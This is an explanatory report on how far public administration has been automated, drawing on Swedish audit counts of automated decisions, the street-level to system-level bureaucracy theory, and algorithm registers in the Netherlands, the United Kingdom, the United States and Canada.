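# Measuring how much of public administration has been handed to algorithms

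## What does it mean to hand an administrative decision to an algorithm?

An administrative decision is a public body's ruling on a person's or company's rights or duties, such as a tax assessment, a building permit, a speeding fine or the refusal of a benefit. Large agencies issue millions of these decisions, and some have used software to do it since the 1970s. Automated decision-making, or ADM, is the use of software to carry out all or part of the process that leads to an administrative decision. The software may be as simple as a payment formula copied from a statute, or as complex as a model that predicts fraud. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, covers that whole range. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from a Senate committee's report on AI, notes that ADM is older than AI and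 need not involve it. Few laws define ADM. In *Netherlands*, a survey of Dutch administrative law, Verboeket and van den Brink (2026) found no statute that defines an automated decision, only policy documents that define it in different ways.

### A benefit claim from start to finish

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) traces a Dutch child benefit claim step by step. Parents register a birth with their municipality. The birth is recorded in a population database, the child receives a personal number, and the data go to the Social Insurance Bank, which pays the benefit. Software there fills in an application, which the parents check. In a standard case, they do nothing else. The software therefore takes over fact-finding before any decision is made. The agency mostly accepts the data as they arrive and relies on citizens to report mistakes.

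Claims then go either to the computer or to a civil servant for a decision. In 2014 the computer issued the decision in 77% of cases. Civil servants handled the rest, which either carried a fraud-risk tag or had an international element, such as a birth abroad, on which the databases held too little information. Some agencies use a machine-learning model for this sorting. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency runs one on claims from parents who stay home with a sick child and passes possible fraud to its staff, according to *Automatiserat beslutsfattande inom offentlig förvaltning* (Hentschel Lund, 2024), a law student's thesis.

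Software can also propose a decision without making it. In some Swedish municipalities, a "robot" (an office program) carries out part of the inquiry into a claim for social assistance and proposes an outcome, which a social worker may then review. Stockholm University's research project *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance* studies how this affects approval rates.

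Standard child-benefit claims have no such pause. Software determines the entitlement and the amount, and continues to do so for years. The amount changes when the child turns 6 and again at 12, but the parents get no written decision unless they ask for one. Software often sends the letters that do go out. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) lists automated letters and the initial selection of benefit applications as typical uses of algorithms in central government.

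The Social Insurance Bank then notifies the body that pays a means-tested supplement, and that body's computers start preparing another application. Mistakes are passed on in the same way and are hard to undo. In the Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues studied, staff who withdrew a decision sometimes could not delete the code that recorded it and could only attach a note saying it was wrong.

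The last example is debt collection in the Australian state of New South Wales (NSW). The government's debt collector, Revenue NSW, used software to issue garnishee orders, which require a bank to hand over money from a debtor's account. It issued 6,905 orders in 2010–11 and more than 1.6 million in 2018–19, including any that weren't automated, according to iTnews' *Revenue NSW unlawfully collected debts using automated system*. The debts were unpaid fines, but some of the people who complained had only welfare payments in their accounts.

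### The forms automation takes

Handing a decision to an algorithm commonly takes one of three forms. In full automation, the decision goes out without an official looking at the individual case. In decision support, software recommends, scores or summarises, and an official formally decides. In risk selection, software picks the people or files that officials will check or investigate.

The forms overlap, and one system can take different forms for different cases. The Dutch fraud tag is risk selection for the claims it catches, but it leaves the other standard claims to a fully automated decision. In New South Wales, the state has photographed drivers since March 2020 to catch them holding phones. A learned model discards the images that look innocent, and an authorised officer reviews the rest before any fine is issued. By late 2021 the state had issued more than 260,000 fines. The NSW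 Ombudsman's *The new machinery of government* (2021), a report to the state parliament, classes this as a "human-on-top" system because a person takes the final step. That is true of every fine, but the software alone decides the cases of drivers whose images it discards.

### Written rules and learned rules

Software also differs in where its rules come from. A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote and could, in principle, set out on paper as a long series of if-then statements. The developers of a learned system choose a set of past cases and a goal, and a training procedure finds the weights that best reproduce the right answers, so nobody writes the resulting rule in advance.

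*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts these systems into five types. Hand-coded systems follow written rules, as in the benefit-eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California. The other four types learn from data. Glass-box models are simple enough for an expert to understand. For example, a county in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect with a logistic regression, a simple statistical model whose weights an auditor can read. Black-box models, such as deep neural networks, are hard to interpret in this way. General-purpose systems are broadly trained models, usually from an outside company, that an agency adapts to its own tasks. Agentic systems act over many steps, often through other software.

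A written rule can be unfair or even unreadable. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone continuously unemployed for more than six months. It can exclude women on maternity leave even though sex is not one of its criteria. In the Dutch child-benefit and tax systems, even IT experts found the decision rules virtually untraceable, because programmers had been adding to old code for years.

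People disagree about whether written rules are AI, which makes counting difficult. The Dutch data protection authority's *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) applies the term "AI system" to simple static algorithms as well as self-learning ones. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) reports that automated decisions are common in Swedish agencies and that none of them use AI. The same software could therefore be counted as AI in the Netherlands but not in Sweden.

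### From street level to system level

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) gives the standard account of how this affects officials. It starts from the street-level bureaucrat, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion. Discretion is room to choose between lawful outcomes. A statute creates it with phrases such as "the decision-maker may", or by making a decision depend on whether someone is a "fit and proper person".

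The officials who awarded Dutch student grants once knew most of their applicants. They guessed at the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and gave girls less than boys on the ground that girls could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Computers came in during the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected. Later, students began entering their own data, and typists' jobs started to disappear.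 In this system-level bureaucracy, the remaining staff design and link the systems, manage production, or answer questions and objections.

Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor or judge could weigh the circumstances. That year the offence moved into administrative law, and a central agency began turning camera records into fines without human intervention. The fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit became a fixed sum, whatever the driver's reason.

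| | Street level | Screen level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Backbone of the organisation | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion in carrying out the law | Ample | Little | None |

The zero in the last column applies to individual cases. Someone still has to turn the statute into code and decide much that the statute leaves open, such as how to define a vague term or which databases to link. Bovens and Zouridis argue that the designers who make these choices have become policy makers, as the caseworkers were before them. In student finance, designers coded one reading of the travel-expenses rules, and an administrative court later rejected it. A caseworker who misread the rules in the same way would have affected only their own cases.

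Automation keeps an official's incidental observations, such as who came by car, out of the decision. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. But automation makes decisions less flexible. Dedyaev argues in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) that a frontline official could soften a rule in one case, whereas softening a coded rule requires someone to redesign the system.

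The theory is limited to large "decision-making factories" that apply detailed law to thousands of similar cases. Its originators left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Later research only partly supports it. Zouridis and colleagues report that inspectors found ways to protect their discretion, and that Jorna and Wagenaar concluded that discretion had become hidden rather than moved elsewhere. They also add data analysts, a group that barely figured in 2002, who search for patterns and work out which files look risky. Ministers and senior managers still keep the formal power.

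According to the 2002 article, the change happened without an explicit debate, which is perhaps the article's most useful observation for anyone trying to measure it. Politicians approved new regulations and new computers but never argued over whether they wanted the result. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher who models how AI could erode human agency, similarly asks how people in society at large would know that this loss had begun.

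### Systems, decisions and authority

There are at least three things to count, and the counts can differ widely. Suppose a government has one income-tax system and fifty chatbots. An inventory of its systems has 51 entries, 98% of them chatbots. If its tax system works at the scale of the Dutch one, which settles some 90% of 11 million returns a year, it makes close to 10 million decisions a year, while the chatbots make none. (Chatbots can still do harm. New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.) Real figures are about as lopsided. In 2019, 13 Swedish agencies issued 121 million fully automated decisions from 112 decision-making processes.

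Authority is harder to count because it depends on who could have changed the outcome. A count of automated decisions can overstate or understate how much authority has been handed over. When a Dutch child turns six and the benefit changes, the law fixes the new amount, so automating that step takes little away from any official. Risk selection issues no decisions, yet it determines whom an investigator will examine. An agency whose staff sign every recommendation unread would also report no fully automated decisions.

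An agency's choice to use an algorithm moves the authority, but it may not appear in either tally. Verboeket and van den Brink explain that this choice is not itself a "decision" under Dutch law, so a citizen who wants to challenge the system, and not just a refusal letter, has to go to the civil courts. In Australia, the NSW Ombudsman warns that courts may not recognise a machine's output as a decision, because the Federal Court has suggested that a decision requires a mental process. Some statutes avoid this problem by attributing the output to an official.

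### Who keeps watch

Most of the public evidence comes from four kinds of institution. An algorithm register is a public list of algorithms that public bodies use. An inventory is the same kind of list, compiled to meet a reporting duty, and often covers only AI. Entries in a register describe systems. The Dutch national register, for example, gives each algorithm a risk category and indicates whether anyone has assessed its impact.

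An audit office chooses which parts of government performance to examine, and it studies a few processes in depth. In *Why are we auditing algorithms?* (2020), the Netherlands Court of Audit said it would independently assess how the government's algorithms work in practice. Its Swedish counterpart examined automated decisions on parental benefit, income tax and learner's permits for drivers. It assessed whether automation had made these decisions cheaper and whether the agencies checked afterwards that they were correct.

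An ombudsman investigates complaints about public bodies, and the one in New South Wales can also open an inquiry without a complaint. It can examine an agency's conduct, including the choice to adopt a system and how the agency tested it. But complaints depend on what people can see, and those who complained about Revenue NSW knew that their money was gone but did not know that software was involved. The NSW Ombudsman later told a parliamentary committee that this use of automation had been unlawful.

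A data protection authority enforces the law on personal data. In the European Union, that law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 22 generally prohibits fully automated decisions, though national law can make exceptions. These authorities also advise on systems that are still on trial. The New South Wales Privacy Commissioner, the state's nearest equivalent, pressed for the phone-camera scheme to keep fewer images and to crop or blur those officers view. The remit of these bodies doesn't cover software that handles no personal data.

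## How many official decisions are already made without a human?

Governments rarely count their decisions, and most of the figures that exist are percentages for a single tax or benefit. The best national count comes from the Swedish National Audit Office's audit of automated decisions, published in November 2020. The 13 agencies it surveyed made 148 million decisions about private individuals and companies in 2019. Of these, 121 million (82%) were fully automated, or about a dozen for every person in Sweden.

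### How the Swedish auditors counted

The audit office (Riksrevisionen) published the full report as *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020). Sweden had no list of agencies that automate decisions, so the auditors had to find them. They started from the official register of agencies, picked out about 70 that handle many cases, and read their annual reports, websites and budget documents. They narrowed these to 20 agencies and asked them directly whether they automated decisions. Fourteen said they did, and all of those except the National Archives answered the survey.

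The auditors say they may have missed some agencies, and they did not survey municipalities, which run social assistance. The totals are also estimates. Agencies don't normally add up their decisions and did so only because the auditors asked.

Of the 148 million decisions, 137 million belonged to the 112 processes in which software can decide a case by itself. The software made 88% of those decisions by itself. Officials handled at least part of the other 16 million in these processes. An official may make the decision, or may only resolve whatever stopped the software and return the case for it to decide.

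None of the 13 agencies used AI to make a decision, but three used it for other steps. The Tax Agency, for example, used a model to sort the free-text notes people add to their returns, and an official then dealt with each note.

The survey also produced a much lower figure of 69%, which is the average share of fully automated decisions across the processes. Several processes were below 20% and others were at 100%. This average gives a small permit scheme the same weight as income tax. In 2019, software decided 89.7% of personal income tax returns, 56% of parental benefit claims and 56% of learner's permit applications. The plain average of those three rates is 67%. But there were 6.7 million tax decisions and only 353,000 permit decisions, so software made roughly 78% of all decisions across the three. This weighted figure is closer to what a citizen encounters, while the plain average describes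 how far automation has spread through the agencies' work.

Counting processes also makes the change hard to date. Swedish agencies automated 13 processes between 1970 and 1999, 50 in the 2000s and 47 in the 2010s (two have no known date). The older processes generally handle more decisions each, and income tax was probably automated in the 1980s, but a chart of processes would put the big change after 2000. It would also miss growth within a process. Parental benefit has counted as one automated process since January 2014, but the share of its decisions that software made alone doubled from 28% that year to 56% in 2019.

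Riksrevisionen cites research in which only 20% of Swedish citizens knew that public bodies automate decisions. Six of the 13 agencies did not tell people they were automating decisions, and one reason they gave was that the law doesn't require it.

### Rates in other agencies

Norway began earlier than most of Sweden's agencies, with a housing benefit system that ran automatically in the early 1970s. Software now settles most tax decisions about individuals, most housing benefit applications and more than 70% of applications to the state student loan fund, according to Weitzenboeck (2021), in *Simplification of Administrative Procedures through Fully Automated Decision-Making*. These figures are shares without the numbers of decisions, so they can't be added up into a Norwegian total to compare with the Swedish one.

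| Decision | Year | Decisions a year | Made by software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax, Sweden | 2019 | 6.7 million | 89.7% |
| Parental benefit, Sweden | 2019 | 3.3 million | 56% |
| Learner's permits, Sweden | 2019 | 353,000 | 56% |
| Student loans, Norway | about 2020 | not given | over 70% |
| Child benefit, Netherlands | 2014 | not given | 77% |

Tax probably ranks highest because the data arrive ready to use. Employers and banks report incomes to the Swedish Tax Agency, which fills in the return before the taxpayer sees it. An official has to handle a parental benefit claim if, for example, it is unclear whether the parent belongs to the Swedish insurance system. The same is true of a learner's permit application if the applicant appears in a crime register or reports certain medical conditions. The Swedish agencies mostly blamed complicated rules for holding automation back.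 Several also mentioned old computer systems and case numbers too small to justify the cost.

These rates describe what agencies have already automated. Straub and colleagues instead estimated how much of the work in 143 million UK government transactions could be automated. Their estimate is sometimes useful for planning, but it cannot fill the British row of a table like this one, because a department that could automate much of its work may have automated none of it.

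### Faster and cheaper, but seldom checked

Parental benefit gives the clearest before-and-after comparison. The share of parents who got a decision within 30 days rose from 88% in 2013, the year before automation, to 94% in 2014. The administrative cost was 23% lower in 2019 than in 2013, even though claims had increased, and the cost per decision fell from 269 to 197 kronor.

The tax figures look even better, but they are weaker evidence that automation saves money. The cost of handling personal returns halved between 2012 and 2019, but the process had already been automatic for decades. Riksrevisionen attributes the saving to moving staff to company returns and to changes in internal bookkeeping.

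Automation also seems to have made treatment more uniform. Every case goes through the same programmed checks, and the same criteria determine which cases go to an official. Ten of the 13 agencies said equal treatment had improved, and the other three found it hard to say. These answers are impressions, though, because the auditors found no analysis that had measured the change.

Whether the decisions were right is harder to establish. Staff at the three agencies that the auditors studied closely knew of no programming error that had produced wrong decisions in the processes under review. That would be more reassuring if the agencies had looked harder:

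- The Social Insurance Agency dropped automated decisions from its routine sampling of payments after June 2020. It planned targeted checks instead, but had not introduced them for parental benefit by October.
- The Tax Agency sampled returns to estimate how much tax was wrongly assessed, but left out those that taxpayers had approved without changes, all of which software decides alone.
- The Transport Agency stopped sampling fully automated learner's permits in 2018 because its samples had never turned up an error.

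The Transport Agency's reason is fair but limited. It learned of the known errors in its automated permit decisions because an applicant complained or an official noticed something. In the wider survey, all but one of the agencies had discovered wrong automated decisions, and they heard about them from citizens or caseworkers almost as often as they found them through their own follow-up.

In a 2016 pilot study, the Social Insurance Agency examined 1,000 randomly chosen parental benefit cases and found errors in 10% of them, affecting 2% of the days paid. Applicants had made the errors, some of them deliberately. Correct code does not help much with such errors, because it still applies the law to a false claim.

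Even when a caseworker is involved, they may not review the whole case. In parental benefit, officials are supposed to deal only with the item that the software flags. If they suspect another error, they are told to leave it alone and either rely on the system to flag it later or accept the agency's earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable. The 44% of decisions not counted as fully automated therefore include many in which a person reviewed very little.

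### Nine million income decisions

The later Swedish evidence covers single schemes. The most useful evidence is on sickness benefit qualifying income (SGI), the yearly income that the Social Insurance Agency expects a person to earn. SGI determines how much that person receives in sickness benefit, parental benefit and several other payments. The agency has to make a new SGI decision each time someone claims one of these payments, about nine million times a year.

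Riksrevisionen's *Fastställande av SGI* (2026) describes three ways those decisions are made. In about 7.5 million cases, software confirms the income already on file after only limited checks. In about 260,000, it decides after comparing new information from the applicant with employers' reports to the Tax Agency. Officials decide the other 1.25 million. Software therefore makes about 86% of the decisions, nearly all of them based on information already on file.

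The auditors tested the results by calculating what each person's SGI should have been from employers' payroll data, allowing a margin of 5% either way. Where applicants had supplied new details, about four in five decisions fell within the margin, and the rest were spread fairly evenly above and below it. Where the agency reused an old figure, accuracy fell as the figure aged. These decisions mostly set the SGI too low, because wages had risen but applicants had confirmed the old income. Most of the gaps were between 5% and 20%.

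The Swedish National Audit Office (Riksrevisionen) estimates that this pattern occurs in about 40,000 decisions a year. Its press release, *Out-of-date income details in SGI decisions*, calls them underpayments. But its method annex, *Bilaga 1. Metod registerstudie* (2026), warns that a gap in one person's case does not prove that the decision was wrong, because the agency may have had information that isn't in the wage data. The estimate is sound for the group but can't be used to identify the 40,000 people. It also leaves out the self-employed and anyone whose income is above the benefit ceiling.

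The 40,000 mistakes equal about half of one percent of the 7.5 million confirmations. A caseworker with that error rate would have a good record, and their mistakes might affect a handful of families a year. At this volume, the same rate affects about 110 people a day, and the mistakes share a cause and affect some groups more than others. In the annex's analysis, private-sector manual workers had 65% higher odds than private-sector office staff of receiving a decision that was both too low and based on an income more than a year old. Municipal and regional employees and people without higher education also had higher odds.

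A problem with a common cause should be easier to fix if someone is looking for it. In April 2025 the agency's internal auditors found no traceable risk assessment or income check for the 7.5 million decisions. The closest thing they found was an annual control that had ended in 2014.

Officials also make many errors in the hard cases they handle, such as deciding whether someone who has lost a job may keep an earlier, higher SGI. When the agency reviewed 300 such cases, it found that staff had misapplied the rules in 39% of them. Decisions that software made after consulting tax data were more likely than officials' decisions to match the auditors' calculation, even after the auditors allowed for differences between applicants. Part of that advantage arises because the software passes the cases it cannot reconcile to officials. Still, the age of the data seems to matter more than whether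 a person or a program makes the decision.

In practice, applicants may also have much of the authority over the income figure used in these decisions. *Analys av inkomstuppgifter*, an analysis by Försäkringskassan, the Social Insurance Agency itself, found that the income the agency settles on agrees very closely with what the applicant stated. The applicant's figure matched employers' reports in only about 22% of all cases.

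*Ersättning för höga sjuklönekostnader* (2023) examines a Swedish scheme that compensates employers for high sick-pay costs, in which decisions are almost entirely automated. The government set up the scheme knowing that automation carried a higher risk of wrong payments.

### What counts as one decision

The SGI figures also show how much a total depends on what counts as one decision. A parent who claims parental benefit sets off two decisions, one on income and one on the benefit. The agency counts about nine million SGI cases a year, while the auditors' dataset has about six million, partly because the auditors left out some benefits and the self-employed, and partly because they defined a case differently. A parent who takes benefit every Friday for three months appears once in their data. An agency that split its claims into weekly decisions could raise its automation rate without automating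 any more of its work.

A count also gives every decision the same weight, whether it renews a permit or takes away someone's income. This matters in the Swedish processes that the auditors studied, because the software was built mostly to approve applications. It cannot refuse parental benefit, even in part, so those claims go to an official. For learner's permits, it can grant an application or dismiss an incomplete one, but staff handle refusals. The 56% automation rate for both therefore mainly reflects easy, favourable decisions. The Transport Agency now believes that the law allows it to automate refusals as well. Doing so might raise the rate by only a few points, but it would be a much bigger change for applicants.

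Sorting decisions into approvals and refusals would not be enough either. The people with outdated incomes had their claims approved but were paid too little, which is harder to notice than a refusal and gives them less reason to appeal. Unless someone weights decisions by their stakes, a total like Sweden's 121 million is best read as the number of cases a faulty rule or an old record could affect before any official sees one. It cannot show how much discretion officials have lost, but it can show a trend if agencies repeat the count with the same definitions.

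## What do public registers and inventories show?

Few governments could repeat Sweden's count of automated decisions. A small number instead publish a list of the systems their agencies use. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) covers 36 of its member countries. All but one used AI somewhere in government, but only six had an open algorithm register. Australia, Canada and Estonia required agencies to report their AI uses to a central repository, which isn't necessarily public. Ten more countries had a repository to which agencies could contribute voluntarily.

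Those answers describe 2023 and 2024. Germany and the United States did not take part. US law has required agencies to report since 2022, so probably at least four countries have a mandatory list.

| | Netherlands | United Kingdom | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | National and local bodies | Mainly central government | Federal agencies, except defence and intelligence | Federal bodies |
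| What they list | Algorithms, including simple rules | Tools that influence public decisions or deal with the public | AI uses, from plans to retired systems | AI systems, including those in development |
| Duty to report | Not in law | Government policy | Statute | Mandatory |
| Latest total | 1,450 (June 2026) | 131 (2026) | 3,611 (for 2025) | 409 (November 2025) |

These totals count different things, so they can't be used to rank the four countries by how much they automate. The Dutch figure includes municipalities and ordinary rule-based software. The US figure leaves both out but includes projects that nobody has built yet.

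### What agencies have to list

By 5 June 2026, 513 public bodies had joined the Dutch Algorithm Register, which held 1,450 descriptions, according to the latest count on its *Dashboard* (2026). Only 41 of these describe high-risk AI systems, 653 describe "impactful" algorithms, and the rest describe neither. An impactful algorithm can be very simple. In one entry, the health inspectorate describes a decision tree that helps it decide which new care providers to look at first.

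The Dutch parliament asked in January 2025 whether registration should become a legal duty. In September the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025), the interior ministry, replied that it did not consider this appropriate yet. It preferred to develop the government's Algorithm Framework, a guide to the rules on responsible use, into a standard that an independent IT auditor could check. The leaders of each public body would then answer to their elected council or board for the result. The ministry also expected two current policy projects, on algorithmic decision-making and automated selection techniques, to affect how urgently public bodies register their systems.

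That alternative has had a poor start. The ministry asked the government's internal auditors to examine both the framework and the register, and they reported in October 2026. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), an article for municipal officials, summarises the results. Six of the eight national bodies in the framework study barely knew the framework. For the register study, the auditors read 37 entries from ten bodies. The administrative fields were nearly always in order, but the field for impact assessments was empty in two thirds of the entries, and the field for weighing pros and cons listed almost only pros.

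Public bodies in the United Kingdom use a template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), to publish who is responsible for a tool, how it works, what data it uses, and what they have done about the risks. The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* lists the standard as mandatory for all departments and for those arm's-length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers) that deliver public services or deal directly with the public. It is only recommended for councils. The mandate covers tools that significantly influence a decision with public effect or interact directly with the public. An assistant that only edits internal memos would normally fall outside it, which helps to explain why the British total is so small.

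Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) reproduces a written answer from February 2026 in which the minister Ian Murray explained how the government enforces the standard. The mandate is policy, not law, and it works through measures such as spending controls. A team that wants money for a tool within the mandate must first commit to publishing a record. This should work well for new tools, but it gives the government less power to enforce the mandate on an old system that needs no new budget. Murray also said that no single reporting mechanism counts every AI tool in use.

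In the United States, an executive order of December 2020 told federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress made this a legal requirement two years later. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the rules. Agencies must update their inventories at least once a year, publish them, and send them to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal management. Each entry is a "use case", a specific scenario in which an agency designs, buys or uses AI to carry out its work. A use case can be at any stage, from a written statement of need to retirement. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies may leave out national security uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*.

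Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) presents it as a step towards public trust and notes that federal bodies have used AI for decades. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies. The fields include a system's purpose, main users, status, data sources, developer and vendor, and whether it draws on personal information. The entries describe the technology in some detail but rarely explain how staff learn to interpret its output or recognise its failures. Readers therefore can't tell how much say officials still have.

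The Government of Canada calls this edition a "minimum viable product". It collected the entries with different instruments at different times and warns that some are incomplete. There is no Canadian trend to report yet. The government's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* commits it to a second version by the end of 2026, and in June officials reported that the draft was on schedule.

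### Totals that follow the deadlines

The Dutch register has the longest run of figures. It opened in December 2022 with 109 algorithms and had 291 by mid-February 2024, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* (2024). The total was 675 at the start of 2025, 1,034 in July 2025 and 1,421 in April 2026. The number of registered algorithms therefore rose about thirteenfold between December 2022 and April 2026, but this does not mean that Dutch public bodies' use of algorithms grew as much.

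Public bodies added 272 descriptions between July and December 2025 but only 135 in the next five months. A rush to meet a deadline is a more plausible explanation than a boom in automation that ended in December. The ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI by the end of 2025, and some had set the same deadline for impactful algorithms. Municipalities, which account for most entries, had no such deadline, so the deadline can't explain the whole pattern.

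The tax authority has a large registration backlog. The finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) told parliament in a letter that the authority had 84 impactful algorithms. It had dealt with 39 of them, merging some, and published 35 entries. Each entry it publishes from the rest will raise the national total without any change in how the authority works. The ministry's benefits agency was due to finish registering in 2026. On 5 December, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported that an algorithm the agency had used since 2022 was still not in the register.

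The British government first published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021, tested it with volunteers, and in March 2024 began making it mandatory for one group of departments at a time. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) gives a total of 59 records in May 2025. Of these, 53 were less than a year old, so about six came from the previous two and a half years, when publication was mostly voluntary.

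By early 2026 there were 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, and the OECD later counted 131. Much of this growth came from a fixed list of tools. The government had promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every tool within the mandate that departments had identified by that March, and it did. The British figures are therefore good evidence that departments publish more records when required to than when invited to, but poor evidence of how quickly they adopt algorithms, because many of the tools already existed when the counting began.

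### How fast did American use grow?

The US total for 2025 is 3,611 use cases. GovExec reports this as a rise of 105% from 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a rise of 69%. The figures differ because GovExec uses an early 2024 total of 1,757 and Brookings uses a later one of 2,133. The later total is the better base, since the early one left out 2024 use cases that were reported late, and comparing against it counts them as growth.

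Even 69% is too high as a measure of adoption. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 in 2025, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop, a news site on government technology, that neither its strategy nor its actual use had changed much. The agency had begun to include research and development projects that it hadn't reported before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Officials at NASA and the Department of Energy told the GAO that their totals had fallen in 2024 because new guidance clarified what counted as research and development. Energy's total then rose by 330% in 2025, to 340.

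| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the early 2024 total | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| With the later 2024 total | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| Later total, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| Later total, without NASA and Energy | about 2,036 | 2,846 | about 40% |

The last figure may be too low, since part of Energy's increase could be real. But using a different total for 2024 and treating two science agencies differently is enough to lower the growth rate from 105% to 40%. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the rise probably came from both better reporting and new uses, "and also NASA."

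Some of the growth is real. At 11 agencies that the GAO examined, entries for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Generative AI accounted for nearly half of the entries those agencies added. A change of definition is unlikely to explain this rise, because such tools only became widely available in late 2022. But more than half of the 282 were not yet in use, because the agencies had only stated a need for them or were still buying or developing them.

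The 2025 inventory as a whole also includes many systems that are not in regular operation. Brookings found that nearly 60% of use cases with a reported stage were pilots or had not reached deployment, and FedScoop puts retired uses at about 9%. That leaves perhaps a third, or more than 1,000, in regular operation. In Canada, Das and colleagues found that 44% of systems were in development and 39%, or about 160, were in production. Inventories should include planned systems, since the public may want to object before an agency switches one on, but a count of what software does now should exclude them.

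More agencies are also reporting. Brookings counts 21 in 2023 and 41 in 2025, nine of them reporting for the first time, while GovExec counts 56 for 2025. An agency's first report raises the total number of listed systems, even if the agency has used those systems for years.

Following each entry from year to year would be the simplest way to separate new systems from newly reported ones, but it requires a permanent identifier, which some agencies don't maintain. Brookings had to match entries by agency and name, and matched just over 1,000. About half of the 2024 entries had no match in 2025. Agencies may have retired those uses, renamed them or dropped them from the list. The published growth rate combines these disappearances with the additions, and nobody knows how large either was.

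### A narrower test for "high impact"

The most relevant US figure for a study of administrative decisions is probably the number of high-impact uses, which was 445 for 2025, or 12.3% of the inventory. In 2024 agencies flagged 351 uses, or 16.5%, as affecting people's rights or safety. The number rose by 27% while the share fell, but the tests differed between the two years.

The Biden administration's test was whether AI controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. The Trump administration's test is whether the output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health or access to services. The new test is narrower, and it is likely to make the most difference for decision support. An official who reads a risk score with the rest of the file can reasonably report that the score was not the principal basis of the decision.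 The agency may then leave the system out of the high-impact count even if officials almost always follow the score.

Brookings found some signs of this, though not on a large scale. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept the status under the new test and 32 lost it. The 32 included nine Justice Department tools for law enforcement, among them software that helps FBI field offices sort threats by urgency. In more than half of the cases, the agency cited the "principal basis" wording. Eight other uses gained the status. Agencies also put 110 uses into a new category for uses presumed to be high-impact that they had decided were not.

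Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it can be hard to tell whether a system is a principal basis for a decision, but easier to tell whether it is part of the decision process at all. An inventory based on the second question would be longer and include many systems of little consequence, but two agencies would be more likely to agree on whether the same tool belongs in it.

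The high-impact category also covers much more than administrative decisions. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, reported 215 of the 445 uses. Its uses include software that summarises clinical data and a voice system for its call centre. Both could do harm if they failed, but neither decides what anyone is entitled to.

The Canadian entries raise a similar classification problem. Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, a category that covers more than office tools. Most decision support and risk selection is internal in this sense because officials use it. The register includes a border agency model that scores parcels for risk and a model that looks for employment insurance cases in which a recalculation would change nothing. Both could affect members of the public, even though only officials operate them.

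### One product, many entries

The entries counted in these totals are not a consistent unit. In the Netherlands, municipalities that buy the same product each enter it separately. If 100 towns use one supplier's software to handle changes of address, the register can gain 100 entries, while the software that settles income tax for the whole country might need only one.

This matters a good deal for the Dutch total, because municipalities account for about 900 of the 1,450 descriptions, and it is hard to tell from the register how many different products those 900 entries represent. The municipal figures also reflect how diligently each town registers, so a council with no entries may still use plenty of software. Amsterdam has 69 entries, Utrecht 45, The Hague 43 and Rotterdam 28. The small municipality of Asten has 13, while the cities of Maastricht and Zwolle have none. Of the 342 municipalities,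 about 145 others also have none.

Registers can also miscount algorithms that public bodies buy. The Dutch auditors found that it was not always clear whether an algorithm's developer or its user should register it, according to Gemeente.nu. An algorithm could therefore be registered twice or not at all. Five of the ten bodies in the study had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought.

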